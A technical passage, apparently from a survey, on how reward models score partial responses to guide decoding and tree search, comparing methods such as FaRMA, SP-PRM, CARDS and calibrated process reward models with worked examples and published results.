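1. Take a prefix and let the reference policy finish it.
2. Score the finished response with the full-response reward model.
3. Train a value function, which is a network that scores prefixes, to predict that score with the smallest squared error.

Predicting the mean minimizes squared error, so one continuation per prefix is enough if there are many prefixes. However, a new policy requires new continuations and a new value function.

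In the 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues object to using expected reward under the policy as the target. In their example, the policy completes one prefix with a response whose reward is 6 or −6, with equal probability, and always completes another with a response whose reward is 4. The prefixes' values are therefore 0 and 4, so controlled decoding prefers the second and gives up the chance of a 6. They argue that a value function meant to improve the policy shouldn't depend on that policy.

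If the policy will write the rest by ordinary sampling, though, the second prefix is better by 4 points on average. The objection applies when guidance continues, because the system can use later scores to avoid the −6 outcome. Using search to finish the response changes the target in a similar way.

Their alternative, FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best possible completion. It alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on whole responses. The other makes each prefix's score match that of its best one-token extension:

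$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[V(x, y_{1:t}) - \max_{v} V(x, y_{1:t}\, v)\Big]^2.$$

Applying this at every position carries the score of the best finished response back to its first token. In the review example, "Very" gets 3 and "Not" gets 1. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data and a flexible enough network, every prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix. The network scores every token in the vocabulary at once, so finding the maximum takes one pass instead of tens of thousands.

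Taking the maximum reintroduces the optimizer's curse. If 50,000 possible next tokens were equally good and their estimated values had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would be too high by about 4.2 standard deviations. Training raises the prefix's score towards that estimate, and this can happen at every position. The maximum is also taken over continuations that the policy would almost never write and that no labelled response resembles. The theorem assumes that the values are exact, so these problems do not arise in it.

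Exact sampling from the KL-regularized policy would score each prefix by summing that policy's probabilities over all continuations. The resulting score is $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which approaches the mean reward when $\beta$ is large and the maximum when it is small. At $\beta = 1$, with the 40% and 70% probabilities above, "Very" scores 2.09 and "Not" scores 0.70. Because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length, Rashid and colleagues used prefix labels instead in 2024. They prove that their method does not match any single KL-regularized policy.

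The two papers compare the methods by average reward, using a separate full-response reward model as the evaluator:

| | Reddit summaries, GPT2-large (2024) | Reddit summaries, Llama-3.2-1B (2025) | HH-RLHF dialogue, Pythia-2.8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Full-response scores (ARGS) | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Prefix labels | 2.36 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| Average continuation (controlled decoding) | 0.32 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
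| Best continuation (FaRMA) | – | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| Policy trained with PPO | 2.41 | 2.05 | 1.92 |

Each average covers 50 or 100 prompts, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.33. Scores in different columns aren't comparable. Prefix labels clearly beat full-response scores in the first column, but the other two differences are small enough to be noise. On HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, the 2024 paper also found no significant advantage over ARGS ($p = 0.46$).

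Controlled decoding, which has the best-justified target for ordinary sampling, came last among the guided methods in every column. It lost even to ARGS, whose scores the theorem allows to be arbitrary. Its target may be harder to learn from noisy single continuations, but the results also come from a rival method's developers, so they aren't conclusive. FaRMA's clearest advantage is speed. It wrote the 100 summaries in 5 minutes, while the other guided methods in the table took about 30. Its better scores could come from the new target or the new architecture, since no experiment separates them.

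Scoring whole responses often works better than scoring unfinished text. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 preferred best-of-10 to guidance with prefix labels in 53% of HH-RLHF comparisons and preferred guidance in 36%. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, the figures were 52% and 29%. However, best-of-10 adds nine times the computation of a single sample, while guiding a 7-billion-parameter policy with a small reward model adds about half the computation of a single sample.

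### Score consistency

Xie and colleagues instead require a reward model to have score consistency, meaning that whenever one response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They argue that guided search with such a model finds the highest-scoring response, whether the search adds a token, a chunk or a sentence at a time.

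The condition is too strict because it can force prefixes to tie. "Very good" outscores "Not bad", so "Very" must score at least as high as "Not". But "Not bad" outscores "Very bad", so "Not" must score at least as high as "Very", and the two prefixes have to tie. The condition is also too weak, because a model that gives every prefix a score of 0 meets it but provides no guidance. The proof works only if every tie breaks in favour of the best response.

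Their training method, SP-PRM, is more practical than the definition. It starts from shortened pairs with inherited labels, then uses a second reward model as a reference:

1. Score both prefixes with the reference model.
2. Discard the pair if the reference model prefers the loser's prefix.
3. Otherwise, weight the pair by $1/H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's predicted preference.

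A score gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 1.4, and a gap of 2 gives a weight of 2.7, so confident judgements count more. The filter removes many misleading labels on shared prefixes. But every label it keeps for a pair of prefixes agrees with the reference model, which is itself a full-response model scoring unfinished text. The method therefore largely trains one reward model to reproduce another's preferences between prefixes. Xie and colleagues defend this by reporting that such models agree with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on more than 65% of prefix pairs.

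After training, the eventual winner's prefix scored higher in just over 55% of pairs at 5 tokens and up to about 65% at 50, a modest change from 57% and 60% before training. Results improved more with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, where GPT-4 rated chunk-by-chunk beam search as good as or better than ordinary sampling on 66.0% of prompts with the original reward model and 70.3% with the retrained one. Removing the reference model, which leaves plain prefix labels, lowered the figure to 62.0%. Plain prefix labels did worse than the original reward model in all six search settings tested on this policy, unlike in the 2024 results on Reddit summaries.

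Better prefix scores may not explain the improvement. Best-of-64 never scores a prefix, yet its result improved by a similar amount, from 70.3% to 75.0%. The additional training may have improved the reward model in general.

Results on GSM8K's grade-school math problems show more clearly that guidance can do harm. With Llama-3.2-3B, token-level guidance by a full-response reward model reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 55.0%. Retraining the reward model raised accuracy to 61.0%, still slightly below the unguided policy. Best-of-16 with the original reward model reached 70.5%.

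### Scoring at block and segment boundaries

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and score less often, for example after each sentence instead of each token. Candidates that differ by a sentence usually differ more in quality than those that differ by a token, and a prefix that ends with a complete thought looks more like the reward model's training data.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's uncertainty to choose where to score a partial response. Its method, CARDS, ends a segment when the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold, because policies tend to be least certain at the start of a new idea. The reward model then scores the response up to that point. If the score $r$ reaches a target $\tau$, CARDS keeps the segment. If the score is lower, CARDS keeps the segment with probability $e^{(r-\tau)/\beta}$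 and otherwise samples a replacement. The target rises as the response gets longer.

Li and colleagues suggest that a full-response score approximates $V^{\pi}$ at entropy boundaries, where $\pi$ is the base policy. They show that scores at these boundaries correlate better with final scores than scores at fixed-length cuts do. But a score can correlate strongly with the final score and still be far from the expected reward, and the content of the next sentence is still unknown when a sentence ends.

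CARDS is much faster than best-of-20, taking 76 minutes instead of 235 to write 100 responses with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The gains in quality are less certain. With Mistral-7B, the average reward was 7.61 under best-of-20 and 12.49 under CARDS, but GPT-4's rating rose only from 7.45 to 7.65. The same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so high reward scores were to be expected. In the 2025 comparison by Rashid and colleagues, CARDS scored below FaRMA on summaries (1.73) and slightly above it on dialogue (1.92).

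A simpler approach is to score fixed-length blocks. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) divides a 128-token response into four blocks of 32 tokens, samples 30 candidates for each block, and keeps the one with the highest score. This generates as many tokens as best-of-30. On HH-RLHF, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it beat best-of-30 for six of eight policies. With Llama-3.1-8B, its win rate over ordinary sampling was 76.0%, compared with 68.7% for best-of-30, and shifting candidates from later blocks to earlier ones raised it to 81.0%. The judge considered only harmlessness, which an opening refusal often settles, so this task favours early scoring.

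To justify scoring blocks, Quamar and colleagues measured how closely partial scores correlate with final ones on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B and a small reward model trained on human preferences. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third, and Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. They conclude that partial scores strongly predict final ones.

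Much of this rise would occur even if the partial scores predicted nothing about the text still to come. After three blocks, the prefix contains three quarters of a full-length response, and a response that ends early has the same partial and final score. Suppose the final score is the sum of four independent contributions, one per block, with equal variances, so that early blocks don't predict later ones. The correlation between the total and the sum of the first $k$ contributions is then $\sqrt{k/4}$, which gives 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87 for the first three blocks. The measured correlation after one block is almost the same, at 0.51. After three blocks it is 0.97, which is higher than 0.87, but this may be because later blocks change the score less than early ones do.

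Differences between prompts could also inflate the correlation, and guided decoding, like best-of-N, needs only the ranking within a prompt.

A fairer test would apply the earlier check for step scores to several first blocks of equal length for the same prompt. The deployed policy finishes each block many times, and the developer compares the average reference label of those completions with the reward model's score for the block, separately for each prompt. If the reward model scored the completions instead, a phrase that fooled it in the first block would probably fool it again in the finished response, and the two scores would agree because of the shared error. Repeating the test at later blocks would show whether the forecasts improve, as long as the developer also measures how much the candidates' averages still differ at that point.

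The result can be expressed as the share of the possible gain that the scores capture. If a random first block leads to an average label of 0.50, the best of eight to 0.70, and the highest-scoring one to 0.60, the reward model captures half of the possible gain. If it captures almost none at the first block, the search should keep several candidates until a later block, where the scores may be more informative.

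## Recalibrating step scores when a different model writes the steps

Process reward models are trained on labelled prefixes, so they avoid arbitrary prefix scores. Many of the labels come from rollouts, which are completions that a language model writes from a prefix. A rollout label therefore depends on the model that wrote the completions. If that model is stronger than the deployed policy, the reward model will overestimate the deployed policy's chances of success, even if it has learned its labels perfectly.

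### What a rollout label measures

To label a prefix $c$, a developer has a policy $\pi_1$ complete it $n$ times and counts the $K$ completions that reach the correct answer. The label $K/n$ estimates

$$q^{\pi_1}(c) = P(\pi_1 \text{ reaches a correct answer from } c).$$

The reward model learns a score $r(c)$ between 0 and 1 by minimizing the cross-entropy loss

$$-\frac{K}{n}\log r(c) - \Big(1-\frac{K}{n}\Big)\log\big(1-r(c)\big).$$

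For a single prefix, this loss is smallest at $r(c) = K/n$. For a group of prefixes that the reward model cannot distinguish, it is smallest when the score equals their average label. The model's input includes the problem and the steps so far, but not which policy will write the remaining steps, so a prefix gets the same score for every policy.

Rollout labels are noisy. With eight rollouts, the label for a prefix with a true success rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.18, and a prefix with a true success rate of 0.1 gets a label of 0 in 43% of cases. This noise affects testing as well as training. The Brier score, a common test measure, is the mean squared difference between forecast and observed success rates. When the true success rate is 0.5, even a forecast of exactly 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.031 against eight-rollout labels.

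### The two parts of the error

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, which introduces a method called BayesianPRM, splits the error under a deployed policy $\pi_2$ into two parts:

$$r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) = \underbrace{r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{policy gap}}.$$

Suppose a strong labelling model solves a problem from a certain prefix 80% of the time and a weaker deployed model does so 50% of the time. If the reward model gives the prefix 0.85, it overestimates the deployed model's success rate by 0.35, of which 0.05 is fitting error and 0.30 is the policy gap. More labels from the strong model can remove only the fitting error. The two errors can also partly cancel. A score of 0.55 is 0.25 below the strong model's success rate but only 0.05 above the deployed model's.

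The policy gap can change the success probabilities without changing which prefix a search should keep. Call the prefix above A, and suppose the strong model succeeds 70% of the time from another prefix, B. If the weak model succeeds 40% of the time from B, A is the better choice for both models and only the probabilities need correcting. But A might begin with a clever substitution that the weak model often mishandles, while B begins with a routine calculation and the weak model succeeds from it 60% of the time. B is then better for the weak model, and no increasing function of the score can rank B above A.

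The policy gap is zero for a finished solution because no steps remain. The gap can therefore affect best-of-N only if the method uses scores from earlier steps, for example by averaging each solution's step scores, but it can affect tree search at every step.

The BayesianPRM experiments tested for both parts of the error, using a reward model trained on rollouts from the InternVL2.5 family of models, which process images and text. On familiar problems with labels of the original kind, the errors centred on zero. They were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weak 2-billion-parameter model wrote the rollouts, the scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems. This last result may combine both parts, because separating them requires rollouts by both policies from the same prefixes.

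Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model, with six policies and found that it overestimated success most for weak policies and hard problems. The model's labels did not come from rollouts alone, so part of the gap may arise because its scores also reflect whether a step is correct, and a weak policy can take a correct step and still have little chance of solving the problem.

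### Fresh rollouts by the deployed policy

The most direct correction is to collect new labels from the deployed policy, and to repeat this whenever the policy changes. Park and colleagues sampled 500 questions from the MATH training set, had the policy write eight solutions to each, and completed every prefix of each solution eight times. With 20 steps per solution, that comes to 640,000 completions, though many are short because they start late in a solution.

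A developer can use these labels to rescale the existing scores. Temperature scaling replaces the score $\sigma(\ell)$ with $\sigma(\ell/T)$, where $\ell$ is the network's output before the logistic function and $T$ is a positive constant. A large $T$ pulls scores towards 0.5 but never past it, so temperature scaling can't bring a score of 0.8 below 0.5. This makes it nearly useless on problems that the policy almost always fails.

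Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function, and histogram binning replaces each score with the average success rate in its range. Both can lower scores as far as necessary, but they give the same corrected score to all prefixes with the same original score. Suppose a score of 0.9 goes with 70% success on ordinary exercises and 10% on competition problems. A map fitted to the exercises would predict 70% for both. Park and colleagues found that these methods often helped with weak policies on MATH500, a 500-problem test set from the same source as the calibration questions. They usually failed on the harder competition problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which were not in the calibration set.

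### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues' own method reads the whole prefix, so it can learn larger corrections for certain kinds of problem or certain points in a solution. They replace the reward model's output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate, then fine-tune that layer and a small number of added weights. For a label $\tilde p$ and a prediction $\hat r$ of the $\beta$-quantile, the loss is

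$$L_\beta(\hat r, \tilde p) = \beta\max(0, \tilde p - \hat r) + (1-\beta)\max(0, \hat r - \tilde p).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, predicting too high costs nine times as much as predicting too low by the same amount. The best prediction is the value that 10% of the labels fall below. The 50% quantile, or median, serves as the ordinary forecast, and its Brier scores improved for every policy:

| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
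|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

The small errors on AIME are less impressive because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the problems in one attempt, so always predicting failure would also give a tiny error. On MATH500, one of the four accuracy measures, average calibration error, got worse for two of the six policies. This measure sorts forecasts into ranges and counts each range equally. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 0.098 to 0.123.

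### Setting the number of samples

Calibrated probabilities let a system spend fewer samples on easy questions. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ samples is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Reaching a target probability $C$ takes

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

samples. For a target of 99%, a success rate of 0.8 calls for three samples and a rate of 0.5 calls for seven. A system that relied on the strong model's 0.8 would draw three samples from the weak model, which gives only an 87.5% chance of a correct one.

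Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile in this formula because an average forecast gives hard questions too few samples. For example, two equally common kinds of question might look the same to the reward model but have success rates of 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the formula gives each question seven samples. That is plenty for the easy kind, but the hard kind then has a correct sample only 52% of the time. The 10% quantile is 0.1, which gives 44 samples and raises the hard kind's chance of a correct sample to 99%. However, easy questions also get 44 samples when two would be enough.

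Sampling this way provably succeeds with probability at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$, where $\tilde\beta$, set using held-out data, bounds how often the true success rate falls below the predicted quantile. With $C = 0.99$ and $\tilde\beta = 0.1$, the guaranteed success probability is about 89%. The proof assumes that $N$ is unlimited, that new questions resemble the held-out ones, and that the reward model always picks a correct answer if there is one.

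Label noise lowers the low quantile, so the formula gives more samples than intended. If every prefix in a group has a true success rate of exactly 0.5, the 10% quantile of eight-rollout labels is 0.25, and the formula gives 17 samples instead of seven. With 64 rollouts per prefix, the quantile rises to 0.42 and the number of samples falls to nine.

For best-of-N, the system sets the number of samples from the question alone. With a maximum of 64 samples and a 99% target, the original Qwen scores led to an average of about one sample per MATH500 question for all six policies, so accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. With the corrected scores, R1-Qwen-7B used 31% of the maximum budget and reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.4% when every question got 64 samples. Llama-3.2-1B, a much weaker policy, used 64% of the maximum budget and reached 46.2%, compared with 47.6% at the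 full budget.

A fixed $N$ of 20 would also use 31% of the budget, so these savings alone don't show that adapting to each question helps. Better evidence is that the easiest MATH500 questions received about a quarter as many samples as the hardest. The benefit of correcting the scores was less clear with another reward model, Math-Shepherd. For Qwen-2.5-7B, sampling with Math-Shepherd's uncorrected scores used 9% of the maximum budget and reached 84.4% accuracy, while sampling with the corrected scores used 10% and reached 83.5%.

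On AIME, the rule with corrected scores assigned 91% to 100% of the maximum number of samples, because any estimate below about 0.07 requires more than 64. The rule therefore uses the most samples on problems where extra samples may not help. Llama-3.2-1B used the whole budget and solved under 2% of the problems. Park and colleagues suggest that a system could instead decline to answer such questions or send them to a stronger model.

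### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression requires the developer to choose the quantile levels before training, and its predictions can cross, for instance with a 10% quantile of 0.4 and a 20% quantile of 0.3. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible. When movement is measured by squared distance and the values are single numbers, the optimal map preserves order, so the lowest starting value goes to the lowest target value and so on up. If the starting values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this map is the quantile function of the target, so an input of 0.1 returns the 10% quantile.

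Their map also depends on $h$, the reward model's internal representation of the prefix. They train two networks, $f$ and $g$, and take the map to be the slope of $g$, written $T(s,h) = \partial g(s,h)/\partial s$. In its standard form, the objective is

$$\min_f \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[f(p,h)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[s\,T(s,h) - f(T(s,h),h)\big],$$

where $s$ is a starting value derived from the reward model's scores and $p$ is an observed success rate. The product $s\,T(s,h)$ favours sending high values to high success rates. The function $f$ acts as a price on each output, and training raises the price of outputs that occur too often until they are distributed like the observed rates. The architecture makes $g$ convex in $s$, so its slope never decreases and quantiles can't cross. Sorting the outputs of quantile regression would also remove crossings, so the more distinctive advantage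 is that a developer can ask for any quantile after training.

Transport requires about as much data as quantile regression. Ma and colleagues used 500 MATH training questions with rollouts by each policy and kept a fifth for validation. With the Qwen reward model, transport reduced the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for their version of quantile regression.

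Several features of this comparison favour transport. The MATH figures include questions used in training. The quantile-regression baseline was a single layer on fixed representations, whereas Park and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward model. Ma and colleagues also used the mean of the transport forecast but the median from quantile regression, and the mean minimizes a squared error such as the Brier score. Even so, transport worsened the Brier score on MATH from 0.143 to 0.216 with the ReasonEval reward model and Qwen-2.5-7B.

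To set a budget, Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over $M$ quantiles $\hat p^{(m)}$ and choose the smallest $N$ with

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[1 - \big(1-\hat p^{(m)}\big)^N\Big] \ge C.$$

In the example with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, a 99% target gives 38 samples, close to the 44 from the low quantile. On MATH500, the two strongest policies came close to their highest accuracy with about a tenth of the maximum budget.

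### Reweighting an ensemble towards lower scores

BayesianPRM can work without rollouts by the deployed policy. It attaches 20 small output networks, or heads, to one reward model, and each head predicts the success rate of a prefix. A fixed random network added to each head keeps the heads' predictions from becoming identical. The method then weights the heads in two stages.

The first stage favours heads that explain the labels well. If head $m$ predicts $r_m$ and $K$ of $n$ rollouts succeed, its weight should be

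$$\alpha_m \propto \big[r_m^{K}(1-r_m)^{n-K}\big]^{1/\beta_1}.$$

A new prefix has no rollouts, so another network learns to predict the weights from the prefix and the heads' scores. It trains on the 20% of the data held out when training the heads. With $\beta_1 = 1$ the weights follow Bayes' rule, but the experiments use $\beta_1 = 0.05$, which is equivalent to counting every rollout 20 times and makes the weights much more concentrated than a Bayesian posterior.

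The second stage favours low predictions:

$$\alpha_m' \propto \alpha_m\, e^{-r_m/\beta_2}, \qquad \beta_2 = 0.05.$$

The final score is the weighted average of the heads' predictions, using these new weights. Suppose three equally reliable heads predict 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 0.63, and the second stage lowers the score to 0.51.

If all the heads predict 0.8, however, the score stays at 0.8. The correction depends on disagreement among the heads, and when the disagreement is small, it is about the variance of their predictions divided by $\beta_2$. A standard deviation of 0.02 lowers the score by less than 0.01, and one of 0.06 lowers it by about 0.07. But all the heads learn from the same strong model's rollouts, so they can agree perfectly on a prediction that is 0.3 too high for the deployed policy. The paper presents the second stage as a remedy for the policy gap,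 but without fresh rollouts it can respond to the gap only where the heads disagree. The paper acknowledges that the best $\beta_2$ varies between datasets and policies and that the correction can only lower scores.

### Better probabilities and better rankings

Park and colleagues' best-of-N tests and those of Ma and colleagues show what better probabilities can do. Both used the corrected score to decide how many samples to draw, then used the original score to choose among them. Any change in accuracy therefore came from the budget. The BayesianPRM experiments tested rankings, because every method chose from 16 candidates using its own scores. The averages below cover four benchmarks of questions about images, with InternVL3-8B as the policy:

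| Method | Rollouts used for the correction | Brier score | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard process reward model | None | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BayesianPRM | Original labels | 0.173 | 56.5% |
| Temperature scaling | Deployed policy | 0.260 | 54.5% |
| Quantile regression | Deployed policy | 0.167 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | Deployed policy | 0.123 | 56.8% |

A single sample was correct 51.8% of the time, and a majority vote among the 16 was correct 54.3% of the time. Better rankings therefore gave modest gains of one or two points over the standard model, and results on individual benchmarks varied by up to about a point between training runs.

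Comparing the two BayesianPRM rows shows that fresh rollouts for the weighting network cut the Brier score by 29% but raised accuracy by only 0.25 points, which is within the noise. The choice depends on each candidate's average score over all steps, so a correction that lowers every average by a similar amount has little effect on which answer is chosen.

Removing the stage that favours low predictions reduced best-of-16 accuracy by about 0.8 points. The stage may help rankings for a reason unrelated to the policy gap. It lowers a candidate's score most where the heads disagree, which makes the system less likely to pick an answer that some heads overrate.

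### Matching the search method to the policy and reward model

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared search methods across many combinations of policy and process reward model on mathematics problems. The best method depended on the policy, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Tree search tended to do better with small policies and best-of-N with large ones. Some reward models guided search poorly when a different model wrote the steps. On MATH500, a 1-billion-parameter policy in a well-chosen combination beat a 405-billion-parameter model when the small policy drew many samples per problem and the large model answered each problem once.

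Park and colleagues' results on MATH500 show similar differences between pairings. The table gives accuracy in percent, with best-of-64 and beam search allowed the same number of candidates:

| Policy | One sample | Best-of-64, Qwen reward model | Beam search, Qwen reward model | Best-of-64, ReasonEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 53.6 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 47.8 |
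| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.8 | 75.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 70.2 | 53.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 62.8 |

With the Qwen reward model, beam search beat best-of-64 for the first four policies but lost for the two R1 policies, which were trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. That reasoning may differ from the solutions the reward model was trained on. The evidence is limited because each beam search ran only once and scored only every fifth step. The beam searches also used the calibrated reward model, while best-of-64 used the original.

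Three of the six policies did worse with ReasonEval than with a single sample, although Park and colleagues found ReasonEval fairly well calibrated before any correction. The Qwen reward model was poorly calibrated but ranked answers well. Calibration error therefore poorly predicts which reward model will choose the best answers. For R1-Qwen-7B with ReasonEval, adaptive budgets cut sampling to 17% of the maximum and raised accuracy from 62.8% to 70.2%, but a single sample with no reward model reached 75.6%. Developers who change the policy should rerun this comparison, including the single-sample baseline, before recalibrating the scores.

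## How tree search changes the value a prefix score should estimate

Even if a process reward model perfectly predicts the deployed policy's success rate from every prefix, a tree search that uses it can keep the wrong prefix. The success rate measures how often the policy succeeds when it finishes by ordinary sampling, but the search samples several next steps and keeps the best. A prefix with mostly poor continuations and a few excellent ones can therefore be worth much more under search than under ordinary sampling.

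### A prefix that only a search should keep

After prefix A, every next step leads to a correct answer with probability 0.4. After prefix B, one next step in five leads to a correct answer with probability 0.9, and the rest do so with probability 0.05. Under ordinary sampling, B's value is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22$, so a score that perfectly estimates value under sampling ranks A above B.

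Now suppose the search samples eight next steps, keeps the best one and finishes by ordinary sampling. From A, the chance of success is still 0.4, because all the next steps are equally good. From B, at least one of the eight is a good step with probability $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$, so the chance of success is now $0.83 \times 0.9 + 0.17 \times 0.05 \approx 0.76$, almost twice A's.

If $c\,s$ is the prefix $c$ extended by the step $s$, the value under sampling and the value under a search that keeps the best of $n$ next steps every time are

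$$V^{\pi}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[V^{\pi}(c\,s)\big], \qquad V^{(n)}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{s_1,\dots,s_n \sim \pi}\Big[\max_i V^{(n)}(c\,s_i)\Big].$$

Rollouts estimate the first quantity. The search needs the second, and the two agree in general only at $n = 1$.

The figure of 0.76 applies when the search always identifies the best next step. Suppose instead that each step's score is its true success probability plus normally distributed noise, whose standard deviation of 0.85 equals the difference between a good step and a bad one. The scores then rank a good step above a bad one in 76% of pairs, and B's value drops to about 0.45. Once pairwise accuracy falls to about 71%, B has no advantage over A.

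Rare but large errors do more damage. Suppose one in ten of the possible next steps after B is a bad step with a flaw that makes it outscore every good one. The search then picks a good step only if the batch contains at least one good step and no flawed ones, which has probability $0.9^n - 0.7^n$.

| Next steps sampled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of B, perfect selection | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
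| Value of B, with flawed steps | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Value of A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The right ranking also depends on when the system selects. If it draws eight complete solutions from a prefix and a perfect checker chooses among them at the end, it succeeds 98% of the time from A and 86% from B, so A is again better. Because the success rate $1-(1-p)^N$ always rises with $p$, a perfect score for sampling ranks prefixes correctly for this procedure and misranks them only when the system selects partway through.

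Scoring each prefix by its best possible continuation instead would not help a search limited to eight next steps choose between A and B. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines value this way, giving a prefix a value of 1 if any continuation reaches a correct, validly reasoned solution, and 0 otherwise. A and B both have a value of 1 by this definition.

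### Errors that pruning makes permanent

Even a score that estimates the right quantity contains errors, so the optimizer's curse applies to every round of pruning. Best-of-N selects only once, from finished responses, but beam search selects at every step. If it drops the last prefix that could have led to a correct answer, it can't recover that prefix later.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, put a lower bound on this risk. They call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer, and model its score as its true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise. Suppose the search keeps one prefix from a batch with $N_+$ viable and $N_-$ non-viable ones. Let $\Delta$ be the largest advantage, before noise, of any viable prefix over any non-viable one, measured in standard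 deviations of the noise. Then for any number $a$,

$$P(\text{the search keeps a non-viable prefix}) \ge \Phi(a)^{N_+}\Big[1 - \Phi(a + \Delta)^{N_-}\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The first factor is the probability that the noise on every viable prefix stays below $a$. The second is the probability that at least one non-viable prefix has noise above $a + \Delta$, which is enough to overcome any advantage. With one viable prefix, 15 non-viable ones and $\Delta = 2$, setting $a = -0.5$ shows that the search goes wrong at least 20% of the time.

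These losses compound, so a search that loses its last viable prefix with probability 3% at each step has lost it by step 20 in 46% of cases. Keeping $w$ prefixes helps, because $w$ non-viable prefixes must then outscore every viable one. It helps less when prefixes share a mistake. For example, eight prefixes that begin with the same wrong substitution can all get scores that are too high for the same reason.

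The bound shows that some risk remains as long as the scores are noisy, but it doesn't show that a wider search fails more often. If the noise were independent and normal, and viable prefixes scored higher on average and made up a constant share of candidates, sampling enough candidates would make the mistake rarer. For accuracy to fall as the search widens, as it does in the table above, the errors must be worse than these assumptions allow, for example because a few flaws receive very high scores.

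### When repeated sampling overtakes guided search

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the coverage of beam search and repeated sampling as the search grew. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH and guided beam search with two kinds of reward model. An outcome value model estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer from each prefix, while a process reward model predicted whether each step was correct. Beam search kept $b$ prefixes and sampled eight next steps for each, ending with $b$ complete solutions. Repeated sampling drew $b$ independent solutions.

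With one solution each, guided search was well ahead of repeated sampling, by more than 20 percentage points with the process reward model on GSM8K. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search guided by the outcome value model at only four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Sampling more next steps while keeping eight prefixes did not help and sometimes lowered coverage.

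The table gives the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the five difficulty levels of MATH:

| Guide and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
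| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Losses were generally largest on hard problems, where people most want search. When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of training, the deficit with the outcome value model on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points at 32 solutions.

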